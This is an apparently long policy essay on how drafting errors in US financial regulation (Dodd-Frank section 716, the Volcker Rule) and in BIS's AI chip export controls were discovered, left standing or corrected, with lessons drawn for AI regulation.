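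The Dodd-Frank Act left much of the detail to agencies. Copeland (2010), in *Rulemaking Requirements and Authorities in the Dodd-Frank Act*, counted 330 provisions that required or allowed agencies to make rules; 182 of these made rulemaking optional. A law firm expected at least 243 rules, and the US Chamber of Commerce expected 520. Copeland considered the final number unknowable, because an agency can cover several provisions with one rule or write several rules under one provision. Errors could therefore occur in the statute, the rules or the connections between them.

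### The foreign banks missing from section 716

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. Section 716 of Dodd-Frank, known as the swaps push-out rule, barred companies that deal in swaps from receiving federal deposit insurance and most loans from the Federal Reserve. A bank that wanted to keep this support had to move its swaps business into a separate company.

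The section made an exception for "insured depository institutions", which normally means banks with federally insured deposits. They could keep swaps that hedged their own risks and swaps on assets that a national bank may invest in. Most US branches of foreign banks lack insured deposits but can borrow from the Federal Reserve on the same terms as American banks, so the ban applied to them without the exception. An American bank could keep an interest-rate swap that protected it against losses on its own loans, but the New York branch of a German bank would have had to give up either the same swap or its access to Federal Reserve loans.

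Senator Lincoln, who sponsored the section, pointed out the problem on 15 July 2010. In the Congressional Record's *Nonbank Financial Companies* (2010), she blamed "a significant oversight" made "in the rush to complete the conference", the negotiations between the House and Senate. Senator Dodd, the chairman of the banking committee, agreed completely. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010), the House had already accepted the text on 30 June. Changing it would have required the House to act again. The Senate passed the bill on 15 July, and President Obama signed it six days later.

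The sponsor described the error before the bill became law, which is unusually good evidence of intent. The first repair still took almost three years. The Federal Reserve (2013) approved an interim final rule on 5 June 2013, six weeks before section 716 took effect. The accounting firm PwC could not see why the repair had taken so long, and noted that the Federal Reserve acted only after the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had provided relief.

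The Federal Reserve made its repair by interpreting the term "insured depository institution". Dodd-Frank took the term's meaning from an older banking law, "except as the context otherwise requires". For some purposes, that older law counts uninsured branches of foreign banks as insured institutions. The Federal Reserve's *Prohibition Against Federal Assistance to Swaps Entities (Regulation KK)* (2014) made the repair final. In it, the Board called the term ambiguous and read it to include the branches, relying on Lincoln's statement and a long-standing policy of treating foreign banks no worse than similar American ones. The branches received the same exceptions as American banks and could ask for the same transition period of up to 24 months.

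Three of the four commenters supported the change. The fourth argued that section 716 was meant to reduce risk to the financial system, and that foreign branches had weaker supervision and less stable funding than insured banks. That may have been a good reason to treat the branches more strictly, but it was weak evidence that Congress had meant to. The Federal Reserve kept its definition.

Banks still wanted Congress to change the statute, according to the trade magazine article *Swap push-out law correction still needed despite Fed fix*. *Drawn Up In the Dark of Night, Dodd-Frank's Unintended Consequences*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that regulation can't fix a problem in a statute. That claim is too strong for section 716, where the statute required readers to consider the context, but it was true of another problem that senators discussed on the same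 day. A minimum capital provision, written with banks in mind, also covered large insurance companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The Federal Reserve told Congress that it had no power under the text to adapt the requirement for insurers, who waited until December 2014 for an amending law.

Congress wrote the foreign-branch repair into section 716 through a government spending law that Obama signed on 16 December 2014. By then the error had been public for four years and five months. Cleary Gottlieb's *Pres. Obama Signs Bill Enacting Significant Amendments to Swaps Push-Out Requirements* (2014) explains that the law also limited the push-out duty to certain "structured finance swaps", which are based on securities backed by pools of loans or other assets. Banks could keep even these swaps if they used them for hedging or regulators had approved the type of security, according to Skadden's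 *Congress Lessens Impact of Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2014).

The law that corrected section 716 also removed most of what the section did. The Mercatus Center favoured the wider change because it helped companies that use swaps to protect themselves against changes in commodity prices, but acknowledged that fixing the drafting error did not require it. Members of Congress who supported only the correction had to accept both changes or vote against funding the government.

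### Five weeks to correct the Volcker Rule

The Volcker Rule, part of Dodd-Frank, bars banks from trading for their own profit and from owning hedge funds or private equity funds. Five agencies issued the detailed regulations on 10 December 2013, about two years after most of them published a proposal.

The agencies had to define a hedge fund. Hedge funds avoid the ordinary rules for investment companies by using two exemptions in a 1940 law, so the agencies defined one as any fund that relied on those exemptions, with some exceptions. But many other investment vehicles use the same exemptions, including pools of trust preferred securities. Banks had sold these securities, which combine features of debt and shares, to strengthen their capital. Small banks usually sold theirs to a pool, which then sold stakes to investors, many of which were other banks.

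The regulations gave banks until July 2015 to sell their stakes, but accounting standards required them to record any losses immediately. A bank that plans to hold a security until it matures does not have to record every fall in its market price, but it must do so if it expects to sell. If a bank carried a stake at $10 million and could sell it for only $6 million, it would have to record a $4 million loss for 2013.

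Six days after the agencies issued the Volcker Rule regulations, Zions, Utah's largest bank, announced that it expected to lose $629 million before tax, or $387 million after tax, according to American Banker's *Zions' Hit from Volcker Rule*. The American Bankers Association sued on 24 December, according to Law360's *American Bankers Association et al v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation et al* (2013). Courthouse News reported its claim that more than 275 banks would lose about $600 million in capital. That estimate came from a party to the lawsuit, but the threat to small banks was serious enough that senators from both parties wrote to the regulators.

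The agencies first tried guidance. On 19 December, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC told banks in their *FAQ Regarding Collateralized Debt Obligations Backed by Trust Preferred Securities* (2013) to check whether each pool qualified for some other exemption, whether its managers could restructure it and whether the bank's stake counted as ownership. This may have helped some banks, but they had to analyse old, complicated contracts in the last days of the financial year. The FAQ could not exempt the pools, because the definition was in the regulations.

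On 27 December the agencies announced that they were reviewing the matter, which the law firm Katten read as the start of a retreat. They approved an interim final rule on 14 January 2014, five weeks after the original regulations. Banks could keep a stake in a pool if it dated from before 19 May 2010, they reasonably believed it had invested mainly in securities from smaller banking groups, and they had bought the stake by 10 December 2013. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies approve interim final rule authorizing retention of interests* (2014) also announced a list of qualifying pools, so banks did not have to search through old documents for those.

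The agencies skipped prior public comment under the good-cause exception. They explained in *Treatment of Certain Collateralized Debt Obligations Backed Primarily by Trust Preferred Securities* (Federal Register, 2014) that banks were about to file their 2013 accounts. The agencies' accounting staff had advised that banks should reflect a change made in January in any 2013 accounts they had not yet issued. A correction in March would have been too late to keep the losses out of those accounts, even though the Volcker regulations did not take legal effect until 1 April.

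Zions Bancorporation (2014) then reduced its expected charge to between $135 million and $145 million. The correction explains only part of the reduction, because market prices for these securities had also risen since September, when they were valued for the first estimate. Part of the remaining charge arose because Zions chose to sell securities that it could have kept. The bankers' association announced in February that it would withdraw its lawsuit.

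The agencies said the change reconciled two parts of Dodd-Frank. Section 171 let smaller banking groups keep counting their old trust preferred securities as capital, and the agencies argued that forcing investors to sell could undermine this. The conflict was indirect, because section 171 protected the banks that had issued the securities, while the Volcker Rule restricted the banks that owned stakes in the pools. A small bank could have kept its capital treatment even if Zions had to sell. The exemption also covered owners of any size, and Zions, with $54 billion in assets, was not a small bank. The evidence that Congress wanted this result is therefore much weaker than the evidence on section 716, but the agencies made this repair about thirty times faster than section 716 was repaired.

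They could do so because the definition was theirs and an accounting deadline gave them a reason to hurry. Scott O'Malia, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, supported the change, saying "Broken rules must be fixed".

The case also shows that public comment on a proposed rule can miss a serious problem. The agencies had asked fourteen questions about how their definitions would affect securities of this general kind, and another about trust preferred securities, but they said nobody mentioned the problem. Small banks may not have expected a rule about hedge funds to affect them, and the loss became obvious only when accountants applied the final definition to the securities that banks held.

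### A double negative and the largest banks

In May 2018 Congress exempted small banks from the Volcker Rule. Section 203 of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act exempts a bank that "does not have and is not controlled by a company that has" more than $10 billion in assets *and* trading assets and liabilities worth more than 5% of its total assets.

The phrase "does not have A and B" has two meanings. It can mean that the bank has neither, in which case only small banks with little trading are exempt. It can also mean, as in formal logic, that the bank does not have both together, in which case a bank that lacks either one is exempt. The table applies both readings to four imaginary banks.

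| Total assets | Trading share | If the bank must have neither | If the bank must not have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2% | Exempt | Exempt |
| $5 billion | 8% | Covered | Exempt |
| $200 billion | 2% | Covered | Exempt |
| $200 billion | 8% | Covered | Covered |

The third bank matters most because many large banks make most of their money from lending and do little trading. Yahoo Finance reported in December 2018 that some large banks were considering the second reading, and estimated that it would leave only the six largest US banks under the rule. Congress could have avoided the problem by writing "or" instead of "and", the same one-word change that the EU made to its privacy law by corrigendum.

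The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution Problems* (2018) concluded that the banks' argument had some merit but would probably fail. It compared the provision to a federal tax on telephone calls whose price "varies in amount with distance and elapsed transmission time". Three judges had disagreed about whether the price had to vary with both or either, but all agreed that the answer depended on context. The context of section 203 was clear, since its title was "Community bank relief" and several members of Congress had described it as an exemption for banks with less than $10 billion.

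The OCC adopted the narrow reading within days of the law's enactment, months before the Yahoo Finance report, and all five agencies formally proposed it in February 2019. In *Bank Regulators Must Correct Flawed Volcker Rule Proposal*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that wanted a wider exemption, argued that the agencies had to follow the literal text. The agencies rejected that argument in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Prohibitions and Restrictions on Proprietary Trading* (2019) and required a bank to meet both conditions to qualify for the exemption. They cited the title, the floor statements and the Senate committee's summary. The rule took effect on 22 July 2019, fourteen months after the law.

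The agencies' reading limited the damage partly because a bank that disagreed would have had to sue its own regulator. Banks tend to avoid doing that, as American Banker's *A big-bank loophole to escape Volcker Rule?* pointed out. A bank that deals with its supervisor every week has more to lose from such a lawsuit than it might make from the extra trading.

This repair left Congress's wording unchanged, and its legal basis has since weakened. The Congressional Research Service expected courts to defer to any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so a court would now decide for itself what section 203 means. The agencies would probably still win because of their evidence of intent, but a bank challenging their reading would have a somewhat better chance than in 2019.

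### Mistakes in the instructions for amending a rule

When an agency amends a rule, it must publish the new text and write instructions for the editors of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules, on which paragraphs to replace. If an instruction cites the wrong paragraph, the new text may end up in the wrong place or an old provision may remain beside its replacement.

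The Volcker Rule makes this harder because each of the five agencies keeps its own copy in its own part of the Code. When they revised the rule on 31 July 2020, some of the instructions contained mistakes. RegAlert's *Prohibitions and Restrictions on Proprietary Trading* (2020) summarises the correction notice, which corrected references to one paragraph and to provisions in the copies kept by the CFTC and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The agencies published the notice on 25 September, eight weeks later and six days before the revision took effect.

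This was the easiest of the four repairs because the policy stayed the same, nobody had to change plans, and the agencies could compare the instructions with the revision they had meant to make. Banking agencies have used the same method elsewhere. FindKnowDo's *Technical Corrections for Updated Calculation of Derivative Contract Exposure Amounts* describes a notice that corrected the amending text of a bank capital rule to match its published explanation. Exporters found the same kind of mismatch in the chip controls.

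### The corrections bill that failed

Senators Lincoln and Dodd were planning a technical corrections bill on the day the Senate passed Dodd-Frank. Senator Shelby, a senior Republican who had opposed the act, introduced one on 5 March 2013. Most of its text makes routine corrections.

The U.S. Senate's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Technical Corrections Act of 2013* (2013) would have changed "amd" to "and" and "feasability" to "feasibility", fixed the table of contents and corrected dozens of cross-references. At least one correction mattered more than these, adding the missing main clause to a sentence about regulating reverse mortgages, which let older homeowners borrow against their homes. Under the added clause, the consumer agency "may, after notice and opportunity for comment, prescribe regulations".

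One item in the bill was new policy that would have let the SEC exempt companies from two Dodd-Frank duties to disclose executive pay, including the duty to compare the chief executive's pay with that of ordinary employees. Nothing suggests that Congress had left this power out by accident. The bill's corrections to the act's part on swaps did not cover section 716, which contained the one error that its sponsor had publicly admitted.

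The bill never became law. The pay exemption gave supporters of Dodd-Frank a reason to distrust it, but even plain corrections were hard to pass. The Mercatus Center argues that fixes looked like surrender to Wall Street, and quotes Representative Maloney, a Democrat, on changes to the act: "It is very difficult to pass them." The House voted 411 to 12 to confirm that ordinary companies using swaps to manage business risks did not have to post cash as security. Dodd had said in 2010 that the act meant this, but the change became law only in January 2015, as part of a bill on terrorism insurance. Party conflict similarly blocked corrections to the 2017 tax act.

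### Staff letters and official answers

Financial regulators also have permanent channels for dealing with faulty or unclear rules. A company can ask the CFTC for a no-action letter by describing what it plans to do and which rule stands in the way. A staff division can then reply that it will not recommend enforcement. The letter binds only that division, not the commissioners, and only the companies it names or describes can rely on it.

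Staff can issue these letters quickly to soften a requirement while the Commission works out a better one, but the letters can last far longer than announced. In November 2013, CFTC staff advised that US trading rules applied to certain swaps between two foreign parties if a dealer regularly used employees in the United States to arrange them. Twelve days later, staff suspended this advice with a no-action letter due to expire on 14 January 2014. They extended the letter repeatedly, eventually with no fixed end date, and the Commission did not adopt a new rule on cross-border swaps until July 2020.

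Relief granted for seven weeks had become the working rule for more than six years. The main criticism of no-action letters is that they can change the law in practice without a vote by the commissioners or the public consultation a rule would need. Someone who reads only the rulebook will not see them, and staff can withdraw them. The criticism is fair when staff renew relief year after year, but weaker when a letter covers a few months while the agency prepares a correction, because the alternative may be enforcing a requirement that everyone expects to change.

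The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators in the EU, publishes answers to questions about how to apply financial law. Anyone can submit a question, and ESMA passes those that require interpreting EU law to the European Commission. The questions give regulators a running record of which provisions people find unclear, but the answers are not binding and cannot correct a provision that is clear but wrong.

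For harder cases, ESMA has had a limited power since 2020 to issue what EU law also calls a "no action letter". It can do so only in exceptional circumstances, for example when two laws conflict or when a duty depends on detailed rules that do not exist yet. ESMA cannot suspend the law, but it can offer temporary relief by advising national authorities on enforcement, and it can tell the Commission what needs to change permanently.

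In April 2020, ESMA asked national authorities not to prioritize enforcement of a disclosure requirement that would take effect the next day. Companies that publish financial benchmarks would have to disclose how those benchmarks reflected environmental and social factors, but the Commission had not finished the delegated acts that would specify what to disclose. ESMA asked for this leniency to last until those acts applied. The AI Act later had a similar problem with missing standards, and legislators had to pass an amending law just before the deadline.

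### How much of this applies to AI?

AI regulators can likewise expect agency rules to be faster to correct than statutes. The Volcker agencies changed their own definition in five weeks, while a statutory change that both responsible senators wanted took more than four years. AI regulators can also expect comment periods to miss errors, since even a two-year process with direct questions did not reveal the problem with trust preferred securities.

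Other parts of financial regulation's record depend on conditions that AI regulation mostly lacks. Bank supervisors are in daily contact with the largest banks, examine their books and can restrain unsafe business even where a rule has a gap. The small banks that Congress exempted from the Volcker Rule, for example, must still operate safely and undergo examinations. The EU's AI Office has gained powers to inspect companies but has little experience using them. BIS can investigate exporters but does not supervise AI developers the way the Federal Reserve supervises banks.

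This matters most for under-coverage. Zions had a strong reason to report over-coverage quickly because it faced a $629 million loss. The large banks that noticed the double negative in 2018 had an incentive to stay quiet, and reportedly considered using the gap. An AI developer whose model falls just outside a rule has similarly little reason to tell the regulator. Unless supervisors already know what the developer is doing, they could miss the gap until the model causes harm.

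Finance also has a settled vocabulary. The Federal Reserve could repair section 716 because "insured depository institution" had a long statutory history, including a record of when the term covered foreign branches. A regulator interpreting "general-purpose AI model" has far less history to draw on. But familiar terms caused problems too, because the drafters of section 716 and the Volcker regulations reused established legal categories for a new purpose without checking everything those categories included or left out. AI rules that borrow terms from product safety or export law carry the same risk, even when lawyers have agreed for decades on what the terms mean.

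## What is the law between the discovery of an error and its correction?

A rule with a known error remains the law until someone with the power to change it does so. Financial regulators often issue no-action letters in the meantime. BIS once relied on a press release for eighteen months, when the Trump administration refused to enforce the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. This was a change of policy rather than the correction of a drafting error, since the text matched what its drafters intended. But exporters were in the same position as anyone subject to a faulty rule, because the agency had announced that it would not enforce the text that still legally bound them.

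### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes its three tiers of countries: close allies were exempt, a middle group could expect approval, and China and similar countries could expect refusal. The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which applied to certain advanced closed models.

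BIS published the AI diffusion rule on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule. According to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Comments were also due on 15 May, so BIS had no time to fix any problems commenters found before compliance was required. Companies could use the new licence exceptions at once, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, so for four months exporters had new permissions and almost no new obligations. The same web page wrongly gave the effective date as 15 January, but BIS warned there that the Federal Register text would prevail.

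On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that its head, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission". It sent a draft for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced the control on remote access to chips.

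Until then, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The table shows how that affected four transactions after 15 May 2025.

| Transaction | Text of the regulations | BIS's announced position |
|---|---|---|
| Selling H100 chips to a Polish company in Poland | Licence needed, unless an exception applied | Not enforced |
| Sending the weights of a covered model abroad | Licence needed, unless an exception applied | Not enforced |
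| Selling H100 chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed | Unclear until 31 May 2026, then enforced |
| Using one of the rule's new licence exceptions | Allowed if the exporter met the conditions | Unclear |

In the first two cases an exporter could reasonably expect BIS to take no action against it, but could not assume that the sale was lawful. Kessler's instruction went to BIS officials, but the Justice Department brings criminal export cases, and the government has five years to act on a violation. The law firm Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from dealing in goods they know were exported illegally. If the original sale to Poland broke the rule, a contractor who later repaired the servers could be violating this prohibition.

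The last row is odder because it concerns a licence exception, which is a permission. An agency can decline to enforce a duty, but it is hard to see how a promise not to enforce could take a permission away. The text supported an exporter who used a new exception to ship something that had needed a licence before 2025. But the agency described the whole rule as rescinded, so a cautious exporter would have applied for a licence anyway.

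### The old duty inside the new rule

The Malaysian case came from an actual drafting problem. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for the most powerful chips everywhere, so BIS removed them from the 2023 provision and relied on the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the older requirement seemed to lapse for those chips too, because the 2023 provision now covered only the weaker chips in the lower tier.

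Nobody can have intended this, since the same press release promised stronger controls on chips. But BIS did not address the problem publicly for more than a year. On 31 May 2026, it stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed the licence. It also said it had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements", but that announcement had covered the whole rule. The narrower description made the 2026 guidance look like a reminder, and Miller & Chevalier took it as one.

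The legal basis was also peculiar. BIS could not rely on the 2023 provision for the most powerful chips, so it cited the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and said it would enforce it only for buyers headquartered in China or similar countries. Exporters had to obey part of a sentence in a rule that BIS had told them to disregard, and the text did not show which part.

The guidance raised further questions. BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using and servicing chips for the time being but did not define the term, as Baker McKenzie, another law firm, noted. BIS also referred to a company's "ultimate parent company" in one place and to "companies" in another, which revived an old argument about whether a firm can have more than one ultimate parent. Within three weeks BIS had to explain, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement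 of License Requirements* (2026), that the guidance applied to computers containing the chips as well as to the chips themselves.

### What the rescission kept

A company that deleted the Diffusion Rule from its compliance manual in May 2025 would have had to restore part of it in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the control on model weights, most of the worldwide licensing system and several licence exceptions. But as Morrison Foerster reported, it kept the exception for advanced computing manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of a rule that brings foreign-made chips under US controls if their makers used certain American technology or equipment. BIS had not singled out either provision in the 2025 announcement.

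Morrison Foerster also described a lack of clarity since May 2025 about the parts of the Diffusion Rule that "codified or reinforced previous BIS guidance". Suppose BIS had advised exporters in a 2024 FAQ to treat a certain kind of order as suspicious, and had then written the same advice into the Diffusion Rule. After the announcement, one lawyer could argue that the FAQ still applied because it never depended on the rule, and another that the rule had replaced the FAQ, so neither applied once BIS abandoned the rule. Formal rescission removes the codified version, but it does not by itself settle whether BIS still holds the older view. BIS could have settled this in 2025 by listing the provisions it was abandoning and the guidance it still stood by.

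### Was the announcement itself a rule?

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, which gives Congress a chance to reject them. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the Act applied to BIS's press release. The GAO decided in May 2026 that it did.

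The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) compared this with an Education Department case. When student loan repayments resumed after the pandemic, the Education Department suspended the usual penalties for twelve months, but payments remained due and interest accrued. GAO had accepted this as a change in enforcement procedure. BIS, by contrast, had told everyone subject to the Diffusion Rule that its requirements no longer applied. Commerce had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO cited as evidence that the announcement was more than a procedural change.

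In GAO's view, the non-enforcement policy could not legally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress, which BIS had not done. GAO considered the planned rescission too preliminary to review. Lawyers disagreed about the decision's practical effect. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, while Baker McKenzie thought the decision changed nothing for firms that followed the rules in force before it. Baker McKenzie was probably closer to the commercial reality, because GAO cannot order BIS to enforce anything and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether agencies have complied with it. But the decision weakened any defense based on the press release that a company might raise if prosecuted in 2029.

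BIS had a better instrument available. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms that those companies own. Less than two months later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule by publishing BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) in the Federal Register. That document is a stay, a binding rule that switches off another rule for a fixed time. Exporters could look up the regulations and find that the duty did not apply. In November 2026 the agency extended the stay to 10 January 2027 with BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). (The notice gives two different dates for the original rule, 20 and 30 September. The second is right.)

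BIS could have stayed the Diffusion Rule in the same way in May 2025, without first seeking public comments. A stay would have forced BIS to decide, paragraph by paragraph, what to suspend, and the missing 2023 duty would have been much harder to overlook.

### The sentence about Huawei chips

The press release of 13 May 2025, which announced new guidance on Chinese AI chips, contained another problem. In the first version, BIS said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The agency had replaced that sentence by 16 May, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), which links to the updated release. The guidance itself did not change.

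| Source | Chips | BIS's position |
|---|---|---|
| First press release | Huawei Ascend chips | Using them anywhere in the world violates US export controls |
| Reworded press release | Chinese advanced chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips" | Industry should know "the risks of using" them |
| Guidance of 13 May | Chinese chips above the control limits, with three Ascend models as examples | Using them without authorisation "risks violating" the controls |
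| BIS officials at later meetings | Chinese chips above the control limits | Most activities connected with them raise an issue |

The difference matters because General Prohibition 10 applies only if an earlier violation has occurred or is about to occur, and the user knows this or is aware of a high probability of it. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS reasoned that Chinese designers probably needed US licences to have these chips made and probably lacked them. That supports a presumption of an earlier violation, but it does not make every use a violation, since a particular chip might have had a licence. BIS advised users to ask their suppliers. It also promised not to act against anyone who obtained a chip solely to test what it could do, whereas under the first press release a laboratory in Germany that took an Ascend chip apart would have been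 breaking American law.

The rewording was a true correction because it brought the summary into line with the document it summarised, and it took only three days. But the new version is still dated 13 May and does not note the change, so a reader who had saved the first version could not tell whether BIS had changed its mind or only its wording. The GAO decision shows the same problem in another sentence. The web version of the release "announced" a rescission of the Diffusion Rule, while the PDF version "initiated" one, and GAO had to ask which was meant.

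The correction did not undo the effects of the original. The Japan Times quoted both versions and reported that China accused the Trump administration of undermining the trade talks in Geneva. On 21 May, after the change, China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The threat might have come anyway, because the guidance itself named Huawei's products.

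The milder wording did not lead to a milder policy. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) reported that BIS officials had since told industry groups that a company could face enforcement for supplying a part that someone else would put in a server containing such a chip. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, called the legal basis for this "unclear", because the supplier of a fan or a cable does not obviously use or service the chip. He asked BIS to set out its interpretation and reasons in an official document. By then companies had a press release, a reworded press release, a guidance document and reports of what officials had said in meetings.

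### How much weight does guidance carry?

Guidance does not bind a court. How much a US judge defers to it depends on whether the agency is interpreting a statute or one of its own rules.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Under the earlier *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading. An agency's view can still persuade them, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept it since. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set a limit. A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its powers and acted reasonably.

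*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) still applies when an agency interprets its own rules. In that case, a Vietnam veteran seeking back payments for a disability disputed the meaning of "relevant" in a Department of Veterans Affairs rule. The Court held that judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own rule, but only under certain conditions. The rule must be genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation, and the agency's reading must be reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgment. Courts should not defer to a reading that is merely convenient for the lawsuit or that unfairly surprises the people affected.

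BIS's statements about Chinese chips would not all fare the same under this test. The written guidance of May 2025 is at least an official position. Remarks to industry groups probably are not, and the Court in *Kisor* gave a mid-level official's speech as an example of what does not qualify. Deference hardly matters for the 2026 guidance on the Malaysian case, because the text already required the licence. BIS also promised not to enforce the rest of the sentence, but that is policy rather than interpretation.

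The law on this is less settled in export cases than elsewhere. *Loper Bright* rests on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act from which Congress exempted export controls. In practice, few disputes about BIS's rules reach a judge and companies need the agency's licences, so its reading usually prevails.

Guidance is more useful to a company defending itself against a penalty. The government may not punish people under a rule that gave them no fair notice of what it required. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court reviewed a $25,000 fine for how a company had handled solvent contaminated with PCBs, the chemicals in the EPA case described earlier. The judges accepted EPA's interpretation of its rule but cancelled the fine because nobody could have known that interpretation from reading the rule. A company that followed an agency's published interpretation has an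 even stronger case. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that a chemical company charged with polluting a river could argue that the government's own regulations had misled it about the law.

A non-enforcement announcement gives weaker protection than a published reading, because the agency has not said that the conduct is legal. The exporter to Poland could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood the Diffusion Rule, but it could say that it relied on a public promise from the head of the agency. Most judges would take that seriously when setting a penalty, and some might accept it as a full defence. After the formal rescission, in which BIS wrote that it had never enforced the rule, a prosecution for such a sale seems very unlikely.

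Guidance can also hurt companies. BIS cannot use it to create a duty, but many export offences depend on what the exporter knew, and a public notice can give exporters that knowledge. Lichtenbaum traces this technique to 2022, when BIS published lists of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of its rules. Anyone who then refuelled a listed aircraft could no longer claim not to have known. The guidance on Ascend chips works the same way.

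Agencies can also withdraw their guidance. The Labor Department told employers in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then withdrew that view in 2010 under a new administration. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the department could do so without asking for comments. BIS's 2009 position on rented computing power lasted longer, until November 2026. If a company relies on an advisory opinion to build a data centre, the agency can replace that opinion before the data centre is finished.

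### When will a court repair the text itself?

American judges sometimes read a statute as if a drafting error had been corrected. The doctrine of scrivener's error covers mistakes where both the error and the intended words are obvious. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered a 1916 statute with misplaced quotation marks. Read literally, the marks put a provision on national banks selling insurance inside a section that Congress later replaced, which would have repealed the provision by accident. The Court read the statute as if the marks were in the right place.

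Judges can disagree even about obvious drafting errors. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 let parties ask to appeal certain orders "not less than 7 days" after the order. Read literally, this made a party wait a week and then let it apply at any time. Congress had plainly meant to set a deadline, and several appeals courts read "less" as "more". Another refused in 2008, reasoning that the words were clear and only Congress could change them. Congress changed them in 2009. The Supreme Court had been similarly strict in *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004). An amendment to the bankruptcy code had dropped the words that allowed a debtor's lawyer to collect fees from the estate, which left a sentence ungrammatical. The Court conceded that the omission might have been a mistake but applied the amended text as written.

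*King v. Burwell* (2015) rested on different reasoning. The Affordable Care Act gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance on "an Exchange established by the State". Most states had left the federal government to set up their exchanges, and on a literal reading their residents would get no credits. The Court relied on how the parts of the act depended on one another, rather than treating the phrase as a slip. It found that without the credits, healthy people in those states would drop their insurance and premiums would keep rising. Since Congress had passed the act to improve insurance markets, six of the nine justices concluded that the phrase also covered federal exchanges. They did so without deferring to the tax authorities, who had read the phrase the same way. Chief Justice Roberts criticized the act's drafting, which included three different sections numbered 1563.

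Neither approach helps with a badly chosen number. BIS had meant to set the 2022 link-speed limit at 600 gigabytes per second, so there was no drafting error to correct when Nvidia's A800 escaped it. A judge could see from the whole rule that BIS wanted to keep such chips out of China, but not whether the limit should have been 400 or 300, or whether BIS should have dropped it altogether, as it did a year later. A judge who chose a figure would be making new policy. That would be especially objectionable in a rule whose violation can lead to prison, because courts are reluctant to extend crimes beyond their text.

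When BIS wrote "kilopascals" instead of "pascals", by contrast, engineers could have shown a court which unit it meant. Someone harmed by a careless threshold from most other agencies can also ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary, but the judge would then send the rule back to the agency to choose another number. Export controls are exempt from this review too.

### Two firms with an error to deal with

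In August 2025, a hypothetical American distributor has a $40 million order for H100 servers from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The distributor's lawyer notices that the 2023 licence requirement no longer covers these chips and that BIS has disowned the rule that replaced it, so the error seems to favour the distributor.

The lawyer should first check whether the favourable words are in the regulations or only in a press release. When BIS accidentally decontrolled some powerful computers in October 2023, the mistake was in the regulations, so the binding text supported an exporter who shipped one to France without a licence before the correction took effect. Here the regulations are against the distributor, which has only a press release to rely on. The press release does not mention sales to Chinese subsidiaries, and everything else BIS has done since 2022 suggests that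 it wants to stop them.

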